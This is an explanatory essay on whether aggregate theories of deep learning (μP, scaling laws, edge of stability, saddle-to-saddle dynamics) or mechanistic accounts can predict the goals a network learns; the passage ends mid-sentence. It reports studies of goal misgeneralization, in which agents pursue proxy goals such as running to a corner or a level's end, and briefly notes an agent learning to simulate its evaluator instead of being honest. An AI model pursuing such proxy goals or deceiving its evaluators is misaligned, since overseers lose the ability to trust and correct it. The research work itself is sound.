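# Statistical-physics theories and mechanistic accounts of neural networks as ways to predict learned goals

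## What are the two kinds of theory, and what would predicting a learned goal involve?

Researchers explain neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind most current AI systems, at two main levels. Some use ideas from statistical physics to predict summary quantities, such as how far a network's error will fall as the network grows. Others examine a single trained network to work out which internal parts produce which behaviour. Both kinds of explanation are relevant to predicting what a network will pursue in new situations. Training often doesn't settle this, and designers would like to know before the network causes problems.

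### Networks and training

A neural network consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals that reach it, counting some more heavily than others, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Neurons are arranged in layers, and a deep network has many layers in sequence. The *weights*, the numbers that set how heavily each signal counts, largely determine what the network computes. The largest networks already had more than 100 billion of these adjustable numbers when Roberts and Yaida (2021) wrote *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*.

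Training starts from random weights. A *loss* function scores how badly the network does on its training data, and *gradient descent* nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, over and over. With all the weights collected in one long list θ, a single step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where ∇L is the slope of the loss and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Nobody writes the finished function by hand. Designers specify how a model learns and not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

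In *reinforcement learning*, an agent (here, a network that chooses actions) learns by trial and error instead of from fixed examples. It receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Its *return* is the total reward it collects, usually with later reward counting for less.

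### A gas, a watch and a network

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. Nobody can follow them all, and to predict the pressure nobody has to. In the simplest theory of gases,

$$p = \tfrac{1}{3}\,\frac{N}{V}\,m\,\langle v^2 \rangle,$$

so the pressure depends only on the number of molecules per unit of volume, the mass of each one and their average squared speed. Two gases whose molecules move quite differently will press equally hard on their containers if those figures agree. Pressure is a *macroscopic variable*, a summary quantity that one can describe and predict without tracking the microscopic parts. A watch does not yield to this treatment. The average size and speed of its gears will not explain why the minute hand goes round once an hour. For that, someone has to look at which gear drives which, and count the teeth.

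An *aggregate theory* of neural networks describes averages and other summary quantities of a network or its training, and leaves out individual weights and circuits. A *mechanistic account* explains a behaviour by the particular features and circuits inside one trained network. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

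Like a gas, a network has a great many components, but that alone does not make averaging over them safe. The formula for gas pressure works because molecules move in a disorderly way. If they all flew in parallel between two opposite walls, there would be no pressure on the other four, and the formula would be wrong. Training imposes a kind of order on a network's weights. Roberts and Yaida grant that it tunes the network's components very finely, and that the complexity of this tuning hides why the network computes one function and not another. They bet that large-scale regularities appear anyway. They point out that steam engineers had working laws of thermodynamics well before Maxwell, Boltzmann and Gibbs derived those laws from the motion of particles. Network researchers also start with an advantage, because they can see the microscopic rules directly, while physicists once had to argue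 that molecules existed.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (April 2026) argue for the aggregate approach in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and name it *learning mechanics*. They define it as a mathematical theory of the training process that describes coarse statistics and makes quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces mechanistic accounts, to biology. Above both they place a psychology of deep learning, which studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

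They also place their own theory at the level farthest from goals, with mechanistic interpretability in between, connecting the two. They reason that meaning is hard to capture in formulas. For example, nobody can write by hand a function that tells dogs from cats given the pixels of a photograph. A quantitative theory of learning will therefore be too low-level, on its own, to answer questions about meaning. Simon offered an analogy in Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an interview from the AI company that supported the work. He said that explaining cognition from quantum physics alone is very hard, but explaining why neurons fire without any atomic physics is impossible.

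### What a learned goal is

A *learned goal* is the outcome a trained system competently pursues, including in situations its training did not cover. This definition concerns behaviour, following Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022). In *Goal Misgeneralization*, they count behaviour as consistent with a goal when it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, even if the system has no internal representation of the goal and no desire to reach it. Researchers can separately examine the network's internals to investigate whether anything there represents the goal.

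The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, gets past obstacles that kill on contact, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

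This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in *out-of-distribution* situations, meaning situations unlike those in training. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for collecting coins. If the agent had got stuck or run into an enemy, that would have been an ordinary failure of capability.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to make the difference precise. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, that it came from something seeking a reward or from a fixed rule that seeks nothing. They say a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. They could compute both probabilities in a small grid world. The probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 for one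 that had memorized a single route and moved at random once off it. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun they attribute a goal by watching what the agent does.

Inferring an agent's goal from its behavior takes care, because an agent that only runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could come entirely from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from a partly learned goal of reaching the coin.

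It was also unclear which wrong goal the CoinRun agent had learned, because "move right" and "go to the end wall" fit its behavior equally well. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by making the end wall permeable. The agent passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. However, its critic, the component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The agent's policy and critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same reward.

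### The cheese and the corner

The running example is a simpler case from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). The agent is a mouse that moves through a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In most training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn the intended goal, "go to the cheese", or it may learn "go to the corner". The second is a *proxy goal*, which earns high reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Both goals call for the same moves when the cheese is in the corner, so the mouse's behavior can distinguish them only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

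Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, define the prediction problem precisely for agents that meet two objects in a maze. Given only the training pipeline, a predictor must output the probabilities that the agent reaches the first object, the second, or neither before time runs out. They score predictions against the observed frequencies using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To predict which goal the mouse learns, a theory would take in the network's architecture, the mix of mazes, the reward, and the learning rule with its settings. It would then output the probabilities that the trained mouse heads for the cheese, the corner, or neither when the cheese is not in the corner.

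A prediction of a learned goal should take the form of probabilities, partly because the random starting weights introduce chance and partly because a learned goal can fall between the obvious candidates. For example, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which destroyed a monster on collision but never earned a reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step test episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it did not pursue shields exclusively.

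A forecaster also has to think of the right candidates. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so no one could have predicted this preference from the reward alone.

### Why the training loss does not decide

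If every training maze has its cheese in the corner, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the corner make the same moves and get the same return and loss, so no measurement of training performance can distinguish them. Shah and colleagues describe the general case as two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Training may produce either one, depending on chance and on the network's *inductive biases*, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

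Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that adding a few mazes that separate the goals does not necessarily help. They scale the return to lie between 0 and 1 and call the share of training mazes that separate the goals α. A corner-seeking policy loses at most 1 in each of these mazes and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it, so if α ≤ ε, training can return a corner-seeking policy. For example, if one training maze in a thousand separates the goals, the policy loses at most 0.001 of average return. If a share β of mazes in deployment separates the goals, and the policy loses more than C in each, its average shortfall there can exceed βC.

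The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they are not modelling inductive bias. Similarly, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralization, but not how likely this is. The paper applies this result mainly to honesty. An agent that learns from an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

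The share of training levels that must separate the goals to reduce misgeneralization varies between experiments. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, whereas the mouse kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of its mazes separated the goals. A theory that predicted learned goals would have to give these numbers, which neither proof does.

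### Forecasting and reading off

*Forecasting* a network's goal means stating it before training, from the setup alone, while *reading it off* means examining the network after training. A forecast lets the designer change the mix of mazes before paying for the training run. Reading the goal off comes later, but it concerns the actual network, whose goal depends partly on chance. If a theory gave the corner a 70% chance, the designer would still want to know which kind of mouse training had produced.

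Testing the mouse in a maze with the cheese moved takes less work than applying either kind of theory, and for mazes it is the sensible thing to do. But someone has to think of a situation in which the possible goals would lead to different behavior, and be able to stage it. That is hard with a more capable system in a messier environment.

Aggregate theory tries to forecast the result of training from what the designer knows beforehand, which Simon and colleagues list as the architecture, data, task and learning rule. In Imbue's interview, Kunin explained that an engineer designs a bridge directly, while someone who trains a network designs only the process that produces it. Learning mechanics aims to connect those early choices to the final network. However, a forecast of the loss is the same for both mice, so a useful aggregate theory would need to predict some other summary quantity that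 differs between cheese-seekers and corner-seekers.

Mechanistic work starts from the weights of a trained network. It studies features that can correspond to things like cheese, so researchers can use them to describe goals, but before training there is no mechanism to examine. To forecast a goal, researchers would have to explain why training builds one circuit rather than another. Simon and colleagues say learning mechanics could help explain this.

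*Quick paper review*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, doubts that learning mechanics will help much. It argues that the programme offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned, let alone of auditing one. That seems a fair description of what the programme attempts. The objection counts heavily against using an aggregate theory to identify a given network's goal. It counts less against forecasting which goal a training setup tends to produce, because a theory might do that without describing the algorithm inside any one network.

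## What has aggregate theory predicted successfully?

Aggregate theory has had its clearest success with *hyperparameters*, the settings an engineer chooses before training starts. They include the learning rate, the network's *width* (how many neurons each layer has) and its *depth* (how many layers it has). The learning rate needs the most care. If it is too low, the network hardly improves, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. An engineer can try a dozen values on a small network, but a dozen full training runs are too expensive for a network with billions of weights.

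Copying the best learning rate from a small network to a large one fails under the usual settings. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a simple image classifier at widths from 256 to 8,192, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest network either performed very badly or diverged during training. Theorists found a correction by studying networks of infinite width.

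### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many molecules and then apply it to a litre of air. Theorists of neural networks similarly let the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit. They can then describe the neurons with a probability distribution instead of tracking each one.

The weights have to shrink as the width n grows, because each neuron adds up n incoming signals. If the weights are random and centred on zero, many terms cancel, and the sum grows only as √n. Starting weights of typical size 1/√n therefore keep the sum about the same size as n grows. Engineers already used this rule when theorists began to study how such networks train at infinite width.

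The answer surprised them. As Simon and colleagues recount, the weights and the internal features hardly changed during training, yet the tiny changes added up to a large change in the output. This is *lazy* training. Since no weight moves far from its starting value θ₀, a linear approximation describes the network well:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta-\theta_0).$$

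Training then amounts to linear regression on fixed features. Theorists can solve it exactly for squared error and predict how well the network will do on new data. But a lazy network learns no new features, so the theory often overstates how much data a real network needs.

*Rich* training appears when the final layer's weights start smaller, at a size proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The output is then close to zero at first, and the other weights must move further to produce the right answer, so the features adapt to the data. Finite networks show the same two regimes. In one demonstration, first published in 2019 and reproduced by Simon and colleagues, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. When the multiplier was 30, the loss also fell,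 but the weights barely moved.

In the lazy regime, the mouse in the maze would have to build its policy from whatever features its random starting weights computed, whereas in the rich regime it could develop a detector for cheese or one for corners.

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and concede that nobody has proved it or stated it precisely. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit from finite size that nothing else could provide.

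### Deriving the learning-rate rule

The *maximal update parameterization*, or μP, is a set of rules for scaling a network's starting weights and learning rates with its width, so that features change by a similar amount at any width. Its best-known rule applies to hidden layers (those between the first and the last) trained with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whether its gradient is large or small.

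Consider one neuron with n inputs, which computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to y. The slope with respect to the weight wᵢ is then g·xᵢ, so Adam moves that weight by about η in the direction opposite to the sign of g·xᵢ. If the network sees the same input again, the neuron's output has changed by

$$\Delta y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta w_i\,x_i \;\approx\; -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i| \;\approx\; -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\; n\,\overline{|x|},$$

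where the last factor is the average size of an input. Every term in the sum has the same sign. The starting weights had nothing to do with the input, so their contributions partly cancelled and grew only as √n. The updates come from the input itself, so their contributions add up coherently and grow as n. To keep Δy the same at every width, the learning rate has to fall as 1/n.

Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 multiplies n by sixteen, so the learning rate must fall sixteenfold. Suppose a rate of 0.001 works best at width 256 and the average input has size 1. One step then changes the neuron's output by about 0.26. At width 4,096, the same rate would change it by about 4.1, several times the output's usual size. A rate of 0.0000625 brings the change back to 0.26. The starting weights shrink only fourfold over the same range, from about 1/16 to 1/64, so each step changes the wider network's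 weights by a quarter as much relative to their size.

With Adam, the first layer keeps the same learning rate at every width, while the last layer needs smaller starting weights and a learning rate that falls as 1/n. Under plain gradient descent, the learning rate for hidden layers doesn't change with width, because the gradients already shrink as 1/n.

### From small models to large ones

If the rules are right, an engineer can tune a small network and copy its settings, with the width factors applied, to a large one. Yang and colleagues tested this on language models by tuning a model with 13 million weights and transferring its settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. They beat the published results for BERT-large, and all the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They then transferred settings from a model with 40 million weights to one with 6.7 billion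 and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model.

Momentum, the learning-rate schedule and the scale of the starting weights also transferred, but settings meant to prevent overfitting did not. Yang and colleagues warn that the tuned values may not transfer to different data. They had theoretical grounds only for transfer across width. For depth, batch size and training length, they relied on tests with Transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

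Developers have used variants of μP for several openly documented language models, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM and Falcon-H1 (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025, *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*). For Llama 4, Meta used an internal technique called MetaP, which may be similar, and configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used μP too.

The original argument for transfer was heuristic. No other scaling rule makes features learn faster in the infinite-width limit, so that limit should be the best available, and the best settings should approach those of the limit as width grows. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) later gave the first rigorous proof that the best learning rate, defined as the one that gives the lowest training loss after a given number of steps, converges to a fixed number above zero, as transfer requires.

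Hayou studied networks that consist only of stacked linear layers, trained with plain gradient descent on squared error. After one step, the output of such a network is a polynomial in η. Under μP, every term beyond the first power of η fades as the network widens. The output then depends on η along a straight line, so the loss is a parabola in η, and its lowest point stays put. For a single training example x with d components, in a network with K trained layers, that point is

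$$\eta_\infty = \frac{d}{K\,\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

which does not contain n. The best rate at finite width approaches this value with an error of order 1/√n, so sixteen times the width should cut the error about fourfold. Hayou also proved convergence for later steps, and showed that under the standard scaling the best rate drifts to zero.

Linear networks trained without Adam are very different from language models. The infinite-width limit alone also doesn't guarantee that the best learning rate settles at widths people can build, and the method would be useless if it didn't. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point to newer evidence that a few summary statistics of the network, which roughly determine the best settings, stabilize at modest widths.

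### Depth, batch size and training length

Engineers make networks deeper as well as wider. In most modern designs each block of layers adds its output to a running total, and with many blocks the total can get out of hand. Wong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness*, show why dividing each block's output by the number of blocks K helps. A small disturbance then grows by a factor of at most 1 + C/K in each block, where C is a constant, and

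$$\left(1+\frac{C}{K}\right)^{K}\le e^{C}$$

however deep the network is. The same kind of bound holds for the curvature of the loss, which limits how large a step can safely be. Their argument needs no infinite limit and no assumption about the starting weights.

Earlier analyses disagreed on how strongly to scale down the blocks, with some recommending 1/√K and others 1/K. In *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice depends on how many weight matrices a block contains. If it contains only one, either scaling is acceptable. Transformer blocks contain two or more in sequence, and a training step changes them all at once, so the product of their changes must also stay small, which requires 1/K. In tests on GPT-2-style language models, the 1/K rule gave reliable transfer and the 1/√K rule often failed.

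The depth rule still doesn't hold fully with AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers of language models use. When Wong and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 2 to 128 layers using AdamW, the best learning rate drifted lower in the deepest models. With Muon, a newer optimizer, one learning rate was best across the whole range.

The rules for batch size, the number of training examples the network processes before each update, are simpler. Under plain gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps gives nearly the same training trajectory. Theorists explain this by treating training as a continuous process with random noise. For optimizers like Adam, the same approach implies that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size means doubling the learning rate.

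For training length there is no accepted theory, only a measured law. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training runs of a model with 208 million weights on between 10.4 billion and 166.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The best learning rate fell with the number of tokens T as

$$\eta^{*} = 24.27\;T^{-0.32}.$$

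The best learning rate is therefore about 2.4 times lower for sixteen times as much text. When the researchers left out one budget at a time and predicted its best rate from the others, their predictions were off by 1.5% on average. Another team had already found the same exponent with AdamW, on other architectures and data, so the two results may have a common cause that nobody has yet identified. The researchers combined this law with rules for width and depth, which let them tune one base rate on their smallest model and use it at every scale. At their largest budget, this method was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a strong baseline.

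### Early and late training

The 1/n rule works, but apparently not for the reason given in its derivation. In AdamW, *weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. Several teams had noticed that μP transfers learning rates well only when engineers raise λ as they lower η, keeping ηλ constant.

Kosson and colleagues traced this to the derivation's central contrast between starting weights, which are random relative to the input, and updates, which align with it. That contrast fades early in training. The weights soon consist mostly of past updates, so they are no longer random relative to the input. The updates also align less well than the derivation assumes, because it considers one example at a time. In the team's experiments with LLaMA-style language models, a batch held 1,048,576 tokens, while no layer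 had more than 6,144 inputs. With so many tokens, the change in a neuron's output for any one of them comes mostly from the others, whose contributions are not aligned with it. At the start of training, the ratio of update alignment to weight alignment grows as √n. In the experiments, this ratio quickly fell to about 1 at every width measured.

From then on, a wide network needs the same relative change in its weights at each step as a narrow one. μP's 1/n rule alone would give the network of width 4,096 only a quarter of the change that the network of width 256 gets. Weight decay makes up the difference. The weights settle at a size where growth from the updates balances shrinkage from the decay, and each step then changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). If ηλ is the same at every width, so is that fraction. Weight decay therefore cancels the effect of the 1/n rule during most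 of training. The rule's remaining effect is to make the relative changes smaller early on, similar to *warmup*, in which engineers raise the learning rate gradually at the beginning of a run.

To check this, Kosson and colleagues replaced the μP scaling with a stronger warmup. A linear warmup was not enough, even when it lasted half the run. Adding an exponential warmup could give good transfer, though it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. ResNet image networks did not need the extra warmup.

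Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, also conclude that μP describes mainly early training, but they recommend a different correction. They raise λ in proportion to the square root of width, so going from a width of 256 to 4,096 would raise it fourfold, whereas keeping ηλ constant would require raising it sixteenfold. Kosson and colleagues hold steady how much each step changes a layer's output, while Fan and colleagues hold steady the size of that output relative to the input. The square-root rule also relies on an exponent measured in Fan and colleagues' experiments, where the largest stretching factor of a weight matrix grew roughly as √(η/λ)·n^0.75. The original μP theory makes the same predictions for both rules, so it can't be used to choose between them.

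A theory's correct prediction about the learning rate is weak evidence that the theory describes all of training. This matters for learned goals because a network can keep changing its features long after the early phase that μP describes.

### The edge of stability

Another successful prediction concerns the *sharpness* of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. Imagine the loss near its minimum as a valley with curvature s, so that at distance u from the bottom it is su²/2. A step of gradient descent gives

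$$u \;\to\; (1-\eta s)\,u.$$

If the sharpness s is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the distance to the bottom shrinks with each step. Above that limit, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the opposite side, so the loss keeps rising. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a sharpness of 200.

In experiments from 2021 that Simon and colleagues describe, Jeremy Cohen and co-workers trained three architectures on small images, computing each step from the full training set. The sharpness rose to the limit of 2/η, then hovered at or just above it while the loss kept falling. They saw this at every learning rate they tried.

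Theorists have since explained why training doesn't diverge. The curvature of a real loss valley, unlike that of a parabola, varies from place to place. When the bouncing grows, it pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. In 2025 Cohen and other colleagues modelled the entire path of training in realistic networks as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature. It is less clear why the sharpness rises in the first place. Theorists have proved that it does in deep linear networks, but they have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

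This result implies that the learning rate not only sets the speed of training but also limits how sharply curved a solution the network can settle into, so it may favour some solutions over others. If cheese-seeking and corner-seeking solutions differed in sharpness, the learning rate could affect which one training finds, but the theory does not predict which would be sharper.

### Scaling laws

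*Neural scaling laws* are the best-known regularities in deep learning. Within a family of architectures, the final loss on new data falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data or the computation spent on training. For size N the law has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(N)\propto N^{-a}.$$

If the exponent a were 0.1, for instance, a network ten times as large would have a loss about a fifth lower. Developers fit such curves to small training runs and extend them to decide how to divide a budget between a larger network and more data.

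A scaling law predicts the loss well, but researchers have to measure its exponent. Simon and colleagues compare such regularities with Kepler's laws, which described the orbits of the planets before Newton explained them. Researchers have suggested several sources for the exponents, such as the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, or a mix of common and rare subtasks within the data. The architecture and the optimizer may also affect them. Researchers cannot yet reliably derive the exponents in realistic settings from properties of the data and the network, although Simon and colleagues cite recent progress. They call the ability to derive the exponents this way a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws.

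### Is the theory useful?

*Quick paper review* judges this record harshly. It says researchers have used learning mechanics mainly to produce more learning mechanics, explaining what experiments had already found. The reviewer considers μP the notable exception, but adds that researchers could find its rules by experiment or derive them from a simple model of stacked linear layers. The reviewer also reports hearing from engineers that the academic theories have not helped them with large language models. In the comments, the reviewer contrasts the theory with simple models of how networks pack many features into few neurons, which took far less mathematics but led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses in production.

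Simon and colleagues anticipated much of this. They agree that a theory of whole language models will take considerable time, but they argue that "local theories" of small parts of the system already help. Besides hyperparameter rules and scaling laws, they cite new optimizers and methods for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data.

The point about toy models is correct. The derivation of the 1/n rule above takes a few lines, and Zheng and colleagues derive the rules for depth using elementary algebra and probability. This counts against the heavy mathematics in which theorists first expressed μP, but hardly against aggregate theory, since Simon and colleagues put solvable toy models first among their evidence. The claim that engineers have found no use for the theory is hard to reconcile with the list of language models trained with variants of μP.

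The reviewer's claim that theory mostly follows experiment is better supported. Experimenters found the edge of stability, the scaling laws, the token exponent of 0.32 and μP's need for a special form of weight decay before anyone could explain them. One commenter argued that if such sophisticated theory is so hard to connect to the best language models, the missing complexity probably lies in the data. The reviewer disagreed, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so generalization must also depend on the learner.

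### Equal loss, different goals

A designer could find the best learning rate for a mouse network of width 256 and transfer it to one of width 4,096. The theory helps keep the wider network's training stable and its features changing at a suitable speed. A scaling law fitted to smaller runs might also forecast its loss. But if seeking the cheese and seeking the corner lead to the same behavior in the training mazes, the designer can't tell from the learning rate or the forecast loss which goal the network learned.

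The derivation of the 1/n rule adds up the sizes of a neuron's inputs without considering what they represent. An input that signals cheese counts the same as an equally strong input that signals a corner. This lets the same rule work for image classifiers and language models, but it leaves out the information needed to predict which goal a network will learn.

Good hyperparameter rules could still make goals easier to study. If a small network and a large one pursued different goals, and one of them was badly tuned, researchers couldn't tell whether size or tuning caused the difference. With both near their best settings, researchers could test whether goals transfer across width as learning rates do. If they did, designers could learn something about a large network's goal by studying a small one. The transfer experiments described here compared networks by their loss, so they don't answer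 that question. To predict the goal, a theory would have to distinguish between features, for example by predicting which ones the network learns first.

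## Can theory predict the order in which a network learns features?

Theory can predict the order exactly for the simplest networks with more than one layer. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, studied *linear* networks, in which each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total unchanged. A stack of these layers can compute only what a single layer could, but training it is more complicated because the error depends on products of weights. Linear stacks therefore show the long pauses and sudden improvements that researchers also see in realistic networks.

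### Two linear layers

Saxe and colleagues start from the correlations between inputs and desired outputs in the training data. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits these correlations into components. Each component pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together. If the data paired living things with their properties, a strong component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

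Let a be the strength with which the network has learned one component so far. It is the product of two weights, one leading into the middle layer and one leading out. If the two start equal, then

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a),$$

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor s − a is the part the network still has to learn. The factor a is there because the slope of the loss with respect to either weight is proportional to the other weight. While both are close to zero, neither gets much of a push. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is

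$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},$$

an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for a while, climbs quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half its final strength at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right).$$

If a₀ = 0.001, a component with s = 4 reaches half strength after about 1.04τ, and one with s = 1 after about 3.45τ. When the strong component is at half strength, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final strength. The loss would therefore fall in two separate drops.

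Depth produces this order. With a single layer of weights and the same data, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and every component would reach half its final value at about 0.69τ, regardless of its strength.

The solution assumes that the inputs are *whitened*, meaning that they vary equally and don't correlate with one another. It also assumes that the starting weights are small and aligned with the components, so that the components don't interfere as they grow. Saxe and colleagues checked the second assumption with simulations on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated by a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. A network with nonlinear neurons did too, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

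The order doesn't always affect the final result, because a wide enough linear network eventually learns every component if it trains for long enough. The order matters if training stops early or the middle layer is too narrow. A linear network with ten neurons in its middle layer ends up with only the ten strongest components.

### From saddle to saddle

A *saddle point* of the loss is a point where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, as at the top of a mountain pass. A network whose weights are all zero is usually at one. If training starts close to it, the slope is tiny and the loss stays on a plateau until some group of weights grows large enough to affect it. The loss then drops, and the network often arrives near another saddle, where some weights have settled and others are still close to zero. Theorists call this pattern *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*.

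For years, theorists analysed the order of feature learning separately for each architecture. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proposed a single procedure for networks with two layers of weights. It treats each neuron in the middle layer as either *dormant*, with weights close to zero, or *active*, with weights large enough to affect the output.

At the start all neurons are dormant, and the network outputs almost nothing. Its error on an input x, called the *residual* r(x), is therefore the entire target. For each dormant neuron, Kunin and colleagues define a *utility*,

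$$\mathcal{U}_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x;\theta)\,r(x)\big],$$

where fᵢ is the neuron's contribution to the output when its weights are θ. The utility is the average match between what the neuron computes and what the network still gets wrong.

In the first phase, which is the plateau, each dormant neuron turns its weights towards a direction with higher utility. The weights also grow, but much more slowly than they turn. The output hardly changes, so the residual stays the same and the neurons don't affect one another.

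The growth speeds up as it goes. In the commonest case a neuron's size grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its utility, so with a constant utility U it needs a time of

$$t=\frac{\ln(1/\lVert\theta_0\rVert)}{2\,\eta\,U}$$

to grow from its starting size ‖θ₀‖ to a size of about 1, where η is the learning rate. Twice the utility means half the wait. The first neuron to reach this size becomes active.

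In the second phase, the active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can, which produces the sudden drop. This leaves a new residual, which gives every dormant neuron a new utility. The dormant neurons keep the size they have already gained, and the first phase begins again. The cycle stops when no dormant neurons remain or when no change can reduce the loss further.

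The procedure gives the order, timing and size of the drops in loss. For a linear network, the maximum utility of a component of strength s is s/2, which reproduces Saxe and colleagues' result that the waiting time falls as 1/s. With whitened inputs and components of strength 4 and 1, the loss starts at ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. It drops by 8 when the network learns the first component and by 0.5 when it learns the second. When two features have nearly equal utility, chance can decide the order, because the random starting weights may make one neuron larger or better aligned than another.

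Kunin and colleagues proved that the procedure matches real training for diagonal linear networks, a simple family, as the starting weights shrink to zero. For ordinary linear networks, their conjecture agreed well with simulations, even when the inputs were correlated. The procedure also closely matched the training of a simplified transformer and of a nonlinear network learning modular addition. There is still no general proof, and loss curves in practice often show no visible steps. Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve may consist of many small steps, which is possible but hard to test.

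The theory also assumes smaller starting weights than engineers normally use. In Kunin and colleagues' notation, μP corresponds to a starting scale of 1, and the clean steps appear at scales far below that.

### Deeper networks

Two papers from September 2026 extend this work to deep nonlinear networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first plateau lasts. They let the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. The time to leave the first saddle then scales as

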